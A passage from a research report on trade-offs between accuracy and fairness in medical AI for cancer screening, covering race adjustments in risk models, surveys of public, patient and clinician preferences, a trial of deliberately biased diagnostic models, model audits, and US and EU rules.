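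Models cannot always replace race with the factors behind racial differences in risk. For lung cancer, Landy and colleagues list possible causes of these differences, including pollution, menthol cigarettes and taking in more nicotine from each cigarette, but few of them appear in medical records. Even after Zink and colleagues added education, income and insurance to their bowel cancer analysis, the family history that participants reported still predicted cancer better in white participants than in Black ones. Until researchers measure the real causes, leaving race out makes predictions less accurate.

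An adjustment for race can also reflect a flaw in the data. One American score for patients in hospital with heart failure assigns Black patients a lower risk of death because they died less often in the data used to build it. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients admitted may have had unusually good access to care. In a hospital serving poorer patients, the score could then underestimate Black patients' risk and direct intensive care away from them.

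### Mixed ancestry, stigma and trust

Racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Were and colleagues note that the United States recently added "Middle Eastern or North African". Some people identify with several categories or none. Cancer studies handle this crudely. Khor and colleagues excluded multiracial patients because there were too few. Zink and colleagues counted people as Black if they reported being Black at all, but as white only if they reported nothing else. A patient with one Black and one white parent who reported both races would therefore get the full adjustment for Black patients.

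Asking about race can itself do harm. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes spending half an hour on a patient-centred visit, then reaching the question "Black, White, or other?" in a heart risk calculator and having to guess the answer or ask the patient. Critics also fear that such questions encourage doctors and patients to see race as a biological cause of disease. The American Heart Association's newer equations leave race out and can use a measure of deprivation based on the patient's postal code.

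None of these studies measured how many patients are put off by being asked their race. Adding race to the lung screening model raised net benefit by about 1%, so the gain would be lost if the question led about 1% of eligible people to stay away, assuming they had as much to gain as everyone else. For drugs to prevent breast cancer, the break-even share is about 4%. It would be much higher where race changes many decisions, as it did for Black women in the advanced breast cancer model.

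A clinic could also make the question about race optional. For patients who decline to answer, or who fit no single category, the model can use the average across groups. This race-blind estimate is less accurate, but patients who decline would have chosen it, and the clinic could tell them how much their result might change if they answered.

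## What do clinicians, patients and the public prefer?

Most arguments about accuracy and fairness come from researchers and philosophers, but several surveys have put versions of the choice to other people. Most Americans would give up about 5 percentage points of accuracy to close a gap between groups, but most would not give up 20. Patients want medical AI to perform well and prefer it to be trained on data from all kinds of people. Clinicians say that biased models worry them, but nobody seems to have asked them how many missed cancers they would accept to narrow the gap. Many survey questions also don't specify whose diagnoses would be missed, so the answers are hard to apply to cancer screening.

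### Choosing a skin cancer model

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which of three models a hospital should use to screen for skin cancer. The question gave only the accuracy figures. The last column below shows what those figures would mean for 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

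| Model | Accuracy overall | Women | Men | Wrong results (women, men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% | 110, 10 |
| Middle | 91% | 90% | 92% | 100, 80 |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% | 140, 140 |

The researchers also offered participants three models for predicting how severe a patient's flu would become. Participants gave more weight to accuracy for skin cancer, where they were warned that an error could shorten a patient's life, than for flu, where an error would mean at most two weeks of unexpected symptoms. Srivastava and her colleagues concluded that people care more about accuracy than equality when the stakes are high.

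The equal model is a poor test of that conclusion because it is worse for both sexes than the most accurate one. Choosing it would be levelling down, which most egalitarians also reject, so people who turned it down may still care about fairness. Only the middle model helps women, and it prevents 10 errors among them while causing 70 more among men. Someone who cares a great deal about women's results could still reject that trade-off. A model with 93% accuracy for both sexes would have been a better test, because it would have raised accuracy by 4 points for women and lowered it by 6 for men.

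The question also gave only overall accuracy. It described the harm of a missed cancer and of an unnecessary treatment, but not how many missed cancers and unnecessary treatments to expect.

In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues investigated what people mean by discrimination. Each of 100 participants saw ten imaginary patients, their true diagnoses, and the predictions of two skin cancer models that were equally accurate overall. Participants picked the model they considered more discriminatory, then did the same for up to 19 more pairs. Software chose each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers, to identify which of four definitions of fairness best matched their choices.

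Equal selection rates best matched the judgments of 73% of the participants. They tended to call a model discriminatory if it flagged a larger share of one group, whether or not more people in that group were ill. Equal accuracy was the best match for 3%, equal false negative rates for nobody, and 24% fitted no definition well. Even a perfect classifier has unequal selection rates when a disease is more common in one group, so requiring equal rates would be a bad rule for cancer screening.

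People may have used equal selection rates because they are the easiest to check. Counting flags takes one step, whereas comparing false negative rates means first finding the sick patients in each group. When the researchers showed a further 20 participants the calculated rates, only 9 made choices that matched equal selection rates. In a version about predicting crime, 17 of 20 did. One participant in the study asked afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" The participants were also younger than Americans in general, and 74% were liberal.

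### How much accuracy would the public give up?

Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of the trade-off, *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*. In August 2023 they surveyed 1,975 American adults, with quotas to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person made 12 choices, four each about lending, insurance and health care.

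Every choice was between a more accurate "equal treatment" model, which ignores group membership, and an "equal impact" model, which gives no group worse results. The researchers randomly varied how much accuracy the equal-impact model lost and how much more often the equal-treatment model misclassified a disadvantaged group. They also varied which group was disadvantaged, how serious a mistake would be, whether the loan or treatment was scarce, and which model was already in use.

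| Size | Chose equal impact when it lost this much accuracy | Chose equal impact when the other model's gap was this large |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 47% |
| 10% | 56% | 53% |
| 20% | 39% | 61% |

In health care, people chose the equal-impact model in 51.9% of cases, slightly less often than in insurance (53.9%) or lending (54.8%). That average depends on which options the researchers included, and would have been higher if they had offered only small losses of accuracy, so it doesn't mean that the public is evenly split on medical AI. The changes in the table are more informative, and they were much the same in all three settings.

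Scarcity made no difference to people's choices. This is surprising, because Sabuncu and colleagues base much of their case for accuracy on the distinction between diagnosis and allocating scarce resources. Perhaps people don't find the distinction important, or perhaps they overlooked scarcity because it was only one of seven lines in a table.

Mourali and colleagues found that serious consequences raised support for the equal-impact model by 3 percentage points, whereas Srivastava and colleagues found that higher stakes led people to favour accuracy. These results may not conflict, because Srivastava and colleagues compared skin cancer with flu and offered an equal model that was worse for everybody, while Mourali and colleagues changed only the severity of a mistake within the same scenario. Together, the studies give little reason to think that people want less fairness in cancer screening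 simply because cancer is serious.

Political party affected people's choices more than any feature of the models, including the loss of accuracy. After adjusting for the options each person saw, Mourali and colleagues estimated that Democrats would choose the equal-impact model 66% of the time, independents 54% and Republicans 33%. Democrats preferred it unless the loss of accuracy was 20%. Republicans preferred the more accurate model in nearly every condition, but were evenly divided when the loss was only 5%.

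Women chose the equal-impact model more often than men (62% vs 49%), and Black participants more often than white ones (66% vs 54%). People were somewhat more likely to choose it when the disadvantaged group was people of colour than when it was women. Mourali and colleagues suggest that self-interest may explain part of the pattern, since women and Black people are more likely to belong to the group for which a model works badly.

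### Would the equal model have helped anyone?

The percentages in these questions are hard to interpret. In the published example, the equal-treatment model is 90% accurate but "20% more likely" to misclassify women than men, while the equal-impact model is 80% accurate. If the equal-impact model makes mistakes equally often for both sexes, it misclassifies 20% of women and 20% of men.

If "20% more likely" is a ratio, the more accurate model misclassifies about 11% of women and 9% of men, so switching to the equal model would nearly double women's errors. If it means 20 percentage points, the more accurate model misclassifies 20% of women and no men, so switching would leave women's error rate unchanged and raise only men's. A woman would have no self-interested reason to prefer the equal model under either reading.

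The same problem affects other combinations in the design. If every gap is read as percentage points, women would benefit in only one of the nine combinations of accuracy loss and gap (a loss of 5 points and a gap of 20), come out level in two, and be worse off in six. A small minority would do a little better, because nearly all of the gap would consist of its own extra errors. A group that made up 10% of the population would gain in three of the nine.

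Yet people chose the equal-impact model more than half the time. Some of them may value equality even when it helps nobody. It seems more likely that most heard "fairer but less accurate" and assumed the disadvantaged group would gain. Mourali and colleagues were unsure whether participants had understood the quantities, so they ran a clearer experiment to find out.

The new experiment covered only loans. Its 594 participants had all passed a comprehension check, and the researchers gave them counts instead of percentages. In one version, the accurate model wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal model wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups, so this time it was clear that choosing the equal model would help women and harm men.

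| Accuracy lost by the equal model | Estimated share choosing it |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 83% |
| 5 points | 68% |
| 10 points | 38% |
| 15 points | 15% |

Support again rose with the gap, from 29% at 4 points to 73% at 20. But at a loss of 10 points, 38% chose the equal model, compared with 56% in the larger survey. The samples and topics differ, so better understanding may not fully explain the lower support.

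The loan experiment is the best evidence available on how the public weighs the two aims, but it is hard to apply to cancer screening. If as many qualified women as men apply, both models wrongly refuse the same number of people in total. The equal model's lower accuracy must therefore come from more loans to people who won't repay them, and respondents were told that such losses reduce the bank's profits. The nearest equivalent in screening is a lower threshold that finds more cancers in one group but raises more false alarms. Those false alarms affect healthy patients, and people may have more sympathy for them than for a bank.

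### What patients want from medical AI

Experiments with patients have mostly tested which features would make them accept AI, without making them trade accuracy for a smaller gap between groups. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, began by interviewing 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona. Most said they would rather see a cancer specialist than use an AI laboratory, even after the interviewers told them the laboratory was more accurate. Several patients, especially those who weren't white, described doctors not listening to them or treating them badly.

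The researchers then surveyed 2,675 American adults, including extra Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents. Each read about a doctor who suspects leukaemia or sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing during sleep) and offers a choice between a human specialist and an AI clinic. With the sample weighted to match the population, 47.1% chose the AI clinic.

Some respondents also read that studies in leading journals had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. This raised the odds of choosing it by 48%, enough to move an evenly split group to about 60% in favour. Others read that human doctors can be biased by racial stereotypes, whereas the developers had designed and tested the AI to prevent such bias. This raised the odds by 10%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

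The comparison does not establish that patients care about accuracy but not about racial bias. Statistically, the assurance could have had no effect or raised the odds by about 30%. The statement about accuracy was also stronger, because only it mentioned published studies. A patient might care very much about bias but not believe a clinic that promises to have removed it. Patients also did not have to give up accuracy to get the unbiased version.

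In Robertson and colleagues' study, Black respondents had 27% lower odds of choosing the AI than white respondents, and the assurance about bias didn't clearly change their minds. Across the whole sample, a promise that a trained counsellor would spend 45 minutes listening to the patient worked better, raising the odds of choosing the AI by 27%. For patients who remember not being heard, a statement about error rates may be no substitute for being listened to. The seriousness of the illness had no measurable effect.

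Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, tested claims about training data more directly. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where AI diagnoses a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits, with features varied at random, and chose one visit from each pair. The figures below show how much each feature raised the chance that someone would choose a visit.

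| Feature | Compared with | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
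| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration | No approval | 11.1 |

Performance was the most important factor across the full range, but much of its effect came from avoiding an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. Moving from a general practitioner's level to a specialist's added less than 6 points, about half as much as representative training data. Moving from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added about 13 points, roughly the same as representative data. Once an AI is reasonably good, patients seem to care about who is in its training data nearly as much as they care about further improvements in performance.

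Some visits used AI trained on data that overrepresented white, male and wealthy people. People chose these visits about as often as visits with no information about the data. Perhaps they assume the data are skewed when a clinic tells them nothing. If so, a developer gains little by not disclosing that a dataset is skewed.

Even a model trained on perfectly representative data can miss more disease in one group, because the disease is harder to see in that group or because the group is small. Bracic and colleagues described the AI's performance as a single level for everyone. A patient who preferred representative data may have wanted fairness for others or a model that works on their own skin. The second motive is reasonable for a rash, since diagnostic AI can be less accurate on some skin tones.

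### Women eligible for breast screening

The closest patient study to this report's main example is an Australian survey by Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. It covered 802 people aged 40 to 74 who were eligible for breast screening, two-thirds of whom had been screened before. Each chose between two screening programmes at a time. The programmes differed in how they used AI, how accurate the AI was, who owned it, how women's data were used, how long results took, and whether the AI "represents" all women, most women (75%) or about half.

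The researchers expressed accuracy as the share of radiologists whom the AI outperforms, from 75% to 100%. The preferences they measured imply that the average respondent valued an increase in representation from half of women to all women about as much as an AI that outperforms another 10% of radiologists. The average respondent would also have waited nearly eight more days for the result in exchange for that increase.

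Ownership mattered far more. Respondents preferred an AI owned by the Australian health department to one owned by a foreign company so strongly that going from the lowest to the highest accuracy on offer would not have made up the difference. They also disliked leaving the reading to AI alone. These preferences concern trust and control as much as detection, and a programme designed only around accuracy and gaps between groups would leave them out.

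The averages combine three different groups of respondents: 40% cared most about accuracy and somewhat about representation, 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% had concerns about it. Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI in ways the community dislikes could reduce participation by up to 22%.

If AI raised sensitivity as much as it did in the MASAI trial, a fall in attendance of only about 8% would leave the programme finding no more cancers than before. The 22% figure comes from what people said they would do in a survey, and far fewer may actually stay away. Still, the risk of lower attendance is a reason for screening programmes to take preferences seriously, even when they think those preferences are mistaken.

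It is unclear how respondents understood "represents". The survey didn't specify how many more cancers the AI would miss among women it didn't represent, or who those women were. Someone who assumed she was in the represented half had little personal reason to object. Only 21% of respondents knew that two radiologists currently read each mammogram, so many were also comparing AI with a service they didn't know well.

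### What clinicians say

*Cautious optimism* (2026), a study from the University of Oxford, reports interviews with 15 clinicians about fairness and accuracy in medical AI. The clinicians valued AI as a support for their decisions but worried about relying on it too much, and about bias from datasets that leave some patients out. They thought openness about AI was essential for consent and trust, but feared that too much information would overwhelm patients and make them less confident. Interviews like these are good for identifying people's concerns, but they can't establish how common a view is or how much accuracy a clinician would give up to act on it.

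In *Algorithmic Bias from the Perspectives of Healthcare Professionals*, Xu and Babaian asked 19 employees of a Boston-area hospital to rate more pointed statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). All 19 were taking a business degree and had recently studied machine learning, and eight had clinical jobs.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I would avoid an algorithm with unfair outcomes | 4.0 |
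| I would avoid an algorithm with biased outcomes | 3.3 |
| I might still use the algorithm if it performs well | 3.4 |
| Age, sex and race should be left out to prevent unfairness | 2.4 |
| Age, sex and race can be used, depending on the problem | 4.4 |
| I would treat the result as a recommendation and decide for myself | 4.4 |

On average, the same people would avoid an unfair algorithm but might use one anyway if it performed well. These seemingly conflicting answers are compatible because a general statement doesn't specify how unfair the algorithm is or how well it performs. With only 19 people, the difference between 3.3 and 3.4 isn't meaningful. They more clearly supported using race and sex where the problem calls for it, which agrees with much of the evidence on cancer risk models.

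Surveys about cancer screening have tended to ask about matters other than the choice between accuracy and fairness. *Primary care provider preferences regarding artificial intelligence in point-of-care cancer screening* (Ahluwalia, Schapira and colleagues, 2025) reports usable answers from 99 American clinicians, 14% of those approached. The survey covered general attitudes to AI and how it should present its results. For all three cancers in the survey, the most popular output was a recommended date for the next screening. More than 90% of respondents said that their medical education hadn't taught them enough about AI, which is a reason for caution about their answers to any technical question on fairness.

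Hendrix (2020), in *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, came closest to giving clinicians a numerical trade-off. In 15 questions, 91 American primary care providers chose between two AI systems for reading mammograms, or rejected both in favour of a radiologist. The systems missed 6%, 11% or 15% of cancers and wrongly flagged 6%, 11% or 15% of healthy women. The systems' training data represented 50%, 75% or 100% of patients well. Each question included the average American radiologist's miss rate, about 15% of cancers, for comparison.

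Sensitivity mattered most. About 41% of respondents gave it more than twice the weight of any other feature. They also valued diverse data and AI whose reasoning they could understand. But the experiment doesn't show how many missed cancers a clinician would accept to narrow a gap between groups of women, because Hendrix gave one miss rate for all women. A doctor could choose a system with diverse data because it seemed fairer, or because the stated miss rate seemed more likely to hold for the doctor's own patients.

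No published experiment appears to have shown clinicians the cancers that two models miss in each group and asked them to choose between the models. Clinicians' preferences are therefore known only in general terms. They want sensitive models, dislike bias, and expect to make the final decision.

### Can clinicians correct a biased model?

Letting clinicians make the final decision, as they wish to, is also often proposed as a remedy for bias. One hospital staff member told Xu and Babaian, speaking of a known bias, "you're gonna automatically correct for that." If clinicians could do this reliably, developers could release the most accurate model and leave doctors to correct its unfairness.

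A randomised trial suggests that they often can't. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians received descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients who had suddenly become unable to breathe properly. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

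The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Another predicted heart failure in overweight patients, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*.

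Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density or body fat, which should have been a warning.

| | Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
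| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. In this trial, bias against particular patients also reduced accuracy, so nobody had to choose between accuracy and fairness.

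The trial doesn't quite refute the interviewee, who was talking about biases that people know about. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice a bias from the model's explanation. Clinicians might do better if their hospital warned them that a model overstates pneumonia in very old patients. The built-in biases were also cruder than most real ones, and the clinicians were reading case descriptions instead of treating patients. But subtler biases should be harder to notice, and a missed cancer is harder to catch than a wrong label on a visibly ill patient, because a radiologist who sees no tumour and gets a low score from the model has no obvious reason to look again.

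### What such answers can justify

How a survey describes a choice can determine the result. The three descriptions below of models A and B from the invented screening example are all accurate.

| Description | Model A (group 1, group 2) | Model B (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Women classified correctly | 90.0%, 89.8% | 89.9%, 89.9% |
| Cancers found | 90%, 70% | 80%, 78% |
| Number of cancers missed | 80, 60 | 160, 44 |

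Judged by accuracy, the models look the same overall, and many people would choose B because its accuracy is equal across the two groups to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. The share of cancers found makes the gap between groups in model A obvious but doesn't show that group 1 is four times as large as group 2. The counts show that B misses 64 more cancers in total, but they make it easy to overlook how badly A serves group 2. A survey that combined overall accuracy with the gap in cancers found would be especially misleading, because choosing B would seem to reduce the gap from 20 points to 2 while losing less than a tenth of a point of accuracy.

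The finding that 65% of Americans would accept a 5-point loss of accuracy can't justify choosing B, because in screening such a loss of plain accuracy could consist almost entirely of false alarms. A developer would first have to find out how people weigh missed cancers against needless recalls, and whether they weigh them differently for different groups.

Most respondents also had nothing at stake. A woman who knew she was in group 1 would do better with A, and a woman in group 2 with B. If she didn't know her group and thought only of her own chances, she would choose A, which finds 86% of all cancers compared with 80% for B. Someone who still chose B would have to care about the gap itself or give extra weight to the women who are served worst. Researchers could separate these motives by telling respondents which group they are in, or that they might be in either. Srivastava and colleagues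 accept that people might answer differently if the model were going to be used on them.

Even a well-designed survey of the whole population has a weakness as a guide to what a minority is owed. In the invented population, four in five respondents would belong to group 1. If everyone voted for the model that was better for them, A would win by a large margin however poorly it worked for group 2. Preferences also differ by party, so a policy that followed the average preference could change with the political balance of the sample.

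Preferences are better evidence about what people value or will do than about matters of fact. They can help decide how heavily to weigh a false alarm against a missed cancer, and they can indicate that women may avoid screening. They are poor evidence about whether a model trained on representative data works equally well for everyone.

People's answers may deserve more weight after longer discussion. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, and met for five days. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, and discussed the advantages of each option in small groups before voting. An independent panel checked the materials for bias.

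The juries weighed accuracy against explanation rather than fairness. They chose between a system that explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than human experts, one that matched the experts and gave partial explanations, and one that beat the experts but gave no explanation. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system, and for matching donated kidneys to patients, 33 did. Only 9 chose it for recruiting staff and 8 for criminal justice. Some jurors who favoured explanations in those two cases pointed out that explanations help people find and correct a system's biases.

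Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, and the organisers made up the accuracy figures to give the jurors a clear choice. But the jurors had time to learn what the numbers meant, and van der Veer and colleagues could record the reasons behind each vote. A jury on breast screening could see the missed cancers and false alarms in each group, and hear from women who had experienced them. It could also consider options that the surveys left out, such as a separate threshold for each group or money for more follow-up appointments. Its organisers would need to over-represent women from the smaller groups, who have the most to lose and could otherwise be easily outvoted.

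## How do developers decide, and what must they show regulators?

Developers can settle the choice between accuracy and fairness without discussing it, because most of the usual defaults in their technical decisions put overall accuracy first. American, European and British rules require some attention to discrimination or to who is in the data, but none sets a maximum gap between groups or a minimum share of cancers that a model must find in each group.

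### Six decisions

| Decision | Usual default | Possible effect of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to predict | Whatever the records contain | A model that predicts costs selects fewer Black patients than one that predicts illness |
| Training data | Patients whose records are easiest to get | Lung cancer models built mainly on white people's data mostly rank Asian participants least accurately |
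| Loss function | Average error over all patients | Each group counts in proportion to its size |
| Measure for choosing a model | Overall AUROC | Among equally accurate models, the developer may pick the one with the widest gap |
| Threshold | The same score for everyone | The classifier finds fewer cancers in a group whose scores run low |
| Release | Good overall results | Some patients get a tool that serves them worse than their existing care |

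Later decisions can't always repair earlier ones. If a developer trains a model to predict costs and then equalises its error rates, this equalises only the errors in predicting costs, and the model still misses sick patients who spend little. Different people also make these decisions. A data scientist usually picks the loss function and a hospital may set the threshold, so each can assume the other has dealt with fairness.

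### Why fairness comes late

In *Fairness as an afterthought*, Banja, Gichoya and colleagues (2023) try to explain why fairness gets so little attention when developers and clinicians work together. Their essay draws on other people's research and four hypothetical cases, and they did no interviews of their own.

Their main explanation is that there is no agreed definition of fairness. They find a difficulty with each of eight versions, which range from leaving race out of the model to letting a diverse team decide. Leaving race out can remove a strong predictor, for example, and a diverse team still needs a way to settle its own disagreements. They conclude that developers and clinicians have to work out a definition for each use. When they wrote, American regulations didn't specify what a fair model was, so a team could skip the question without breaking a rule.

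Banja and colleagues add workplace reasons. Data scientists usually train as engineers and learn little about fairness. Companies want a return on their investment, and some refuse to open their models to inspection because competitors might benefit. They cite a report that developers sometimes run fairness software just before release, "as a last box to check". They also quote a data scientist from another team's interview study, who said "we're not wondering if what we're doing is ethical or not".

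A few quotations can't show how common these attitudes are. Banja and colleagues themselves believe that no developer wants to release an obviously unfair model, and they point out that IBM, Microsoft and others have built free tools for reducing bias. Developers therefore don't lack software, but Mittelstadt and colleagues found that such tools can close a gap by levelling down.

One of the hypothetical cases shows why clinicians need to take part. A hospital wants to predict which patients will miss an appointment so it can book a second patient into the same slot. When the prediction is wrong, both patients turn up and each gets a shorter visit. This would mostly affect poorer patients, because they miss more appointments, often for reasons they can't control. A data scientist working alone might try to equalise the error rates. Someone who knows the clinic's timetable is more likely to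 think of what Banja and colleagues suggest, which is to change how the clinic uses the predictions by double-booking only short visits or quiet times of the week.

### What published models report

Developers who check for fairness rarely report it in the terms fairness researchers use. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched for influential papers on models that predict heart disease or severe COVID-19. None of the 45 papers they found evaluated a fairness metric such as equal opportunity. They had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better because those models appeared after fairness research was well under way.

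Some of the 45 papers compared AUROC between men and women or between racial groups, but they rarely discussed what the differences meant for patients. Eight papers fitted separate models for each sex, and none did so for racial or ethnic groups.

Rountree and colleagues blame a shortage of diverse data and a lack of clear advice on which metrics to use. Of the 14 heart disease papers that recorded race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half of their participants from one group. But a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. One of the studies used more than 9 million patient records, with under 15% from people who reported an ethnic origin other than white. Even 10% would be 900,000 people, enough to measure error rates in several minority groups.

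The review covers two diseases, neither of them cancer, and only highly cited papers up to November 2023. It also can't show what companies check privately, since a developer may have measured gaps between groups and left them out of the paper.

The complaint about unclear advice has more support. In their review of 63 fairness metrics, Matos and colleagues found 12 conflicting schemes for classifying them. Only one metric, subgroup net benefit, measures whether a model's decisions do more good than harm in each group. Another 47 measure other kinds of performance against recorded outcomes, so using them means assuming those records are correct. Researchers still disagree about whether to require equality between groups or a minimum standard for each. The main reporting guidelines for medical prediction models mention fairness only cautiously and give few specifics, so developers have few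 rules to follow when reporting it.

### What an audit takes

Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, show what a hospital can learn by auditing the models it uses. They audited two models at Stanford that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Clinicians use the estimates to decide which patients to invite to discuss the care they want near the end of life. One model came from Epic, which supplies the hospital's records software, and the other from Stanford.

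To avoid waiting a year for results, the auditors asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year, or within two years for patients in primary care. If the clinician said no, the auditors counted the patient as one the model should flag. The table gives the results for cancer patients in hospital.

| | Epic model | Stanford model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (predicted risk of death) | 45% | 25% |
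| Patients flagged | 21% | 75% |
| Sensitivity | 27% | 89% |
| Flags that were correct | 88% | 82% |

Of the 22 Hispanic patients who needed flagging and whose race was recorded as "Other", the Epic model flagged only 2, and it flagged none of the 13 men. The Stanford model had no significant gap for this group on the cancer wards. Choosing the Stanford model would therefore level up by flagging more of the patients the Epic model missed, but staff would have to hold conversations with three-quarters of their patients. Lowering the Epic model's threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement.

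These figures are uncertain for several reasons. Two oncologists supplied all the answers for the cancer patients, and some patients were counted more than once because they returned to hospital. The clinicians could see the Stanford model's flags, which may have made the model look better than it was. In earlier studies, answers to the question about surprise identified anywhere from 12% to 93% of the patients who later died. If doctors overlook approaching death more often in one group, an audit based on their judgement will contain the same error.

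An audit took 115 hours of work on average, about three weeks for one person, spread over 8 to 10 months. Lu and colleagues think they could repeat it in 75 hours. Most of the time went into processing data and persuading busy clinicians to answer. In two of the three settings, organising gifts of chocolate took more than 20 hours. An audit is little work compared with building a model, but auditing a screening classifier would take longer, because the auditors would have to wait to learn which cancers the screen had missed.

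After seeing the results, the people responsible for using the models filled in a survey. In all ten responses, they said that performance in subgroups would affect the decision to use a model. They named poor demographic records as a barrier to regular audits in eight responses, and lack of access to data in five. One respondent doubted that a model could be fair or unfair in itself, because flagging more patients in one group could be good for them in one context and bad in another. Banja and colleagues describe such a case, in which staff use a prediction of death to press families to stop treatment. A false alarm there could lead to a patient's death, whereas at Stanford it leads to a conversation that the patient didn't yet need.

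These comments are weak evidence of what decision makers do in general, because all the respondents co-authored the study. The survey asked whether each result would affect their decision, but didn't ask how large a gap would make them reject a model. In primary care, the Epic model flagged only 2 of the 25 patients aged 61 to 80 that it should have flagged, yet both respondents were enthusiastic about it and trusted it for its purpose. They may have cared more about false alarms, since 83% of its flags were correct.

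### The American rules

Since Banja and colleagues wrote, the United States has adopted a rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms. It comes under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. *HHS Extends the Antidiscrimination Provisions of the Affordable Care Act*, a legal summary, sets out three duties in the 2024 rule, known as § 92.210:

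- A health provider must not discriminate through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses that take race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input.
- For each of those tools, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The rule applies to hospitals and clinics, not to the companies that build the models. It covers tools that assess patients or recommend care, but not those for scheduling or staffing, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. It sets no permitted gap between patient groups and no minimum sensitivity, and regulators haven't said how often a provider must check a tool.

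The duties to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination depend on a tool's inputs, so they may not cover tools that take only a medical image. The chest X-ray networks that missed more disease in Black patients were of this kind. A hospital using such a network must still not discriminate, but it may have no duty to look for problems. The duties clearly do apply to a lung cancer model that includes race to correct an underestimate.

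Two changes in 2026 may affect how the rule works. In June, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed the parts of the 2024 regulation that a federal court had struck down. Those parts concern gender identity and don't include § 92.210, so it remains in force. In July HHS, the federal health department, ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. The department's civil rights director said it would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

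Most gaps in missed cancers are unintended, so the change removes one legal reason to look for racial gaps. It may also make some remedies riskier, because the department deleted a provision that let providers give special consideration to race when a programme was not serving some groups adequately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). A hospital that lowered its threshold for Black patients might once have relied on that provision. LeadingAge notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 borrows its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so officials may now read § 92.210 more narrowly for race. Section 1557 relies on other laws for sex, age and disability.

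The "four-fifths rule" comes from American employment practice. Under the rule, a group's selection rate is suspect if it falls below 80% of another's. People sometimes treat this as a legal limit on gaps, but Matos and colleagues point out that the ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact in law. The rule would also suit screening badly, because it is a looser version of equal selection rates.

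Developers deal mainly with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommended testing on patients who represent the intended users and reporting performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. The guidance was not binding and set no general limit on differences in performance between groups. A developer could therefore report a gap and still argue that the device's benefits outweighed its risks.

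### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage the systems' risks, use sufficiently representative data, and examine that data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. Under strict safeguards, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure for any group.

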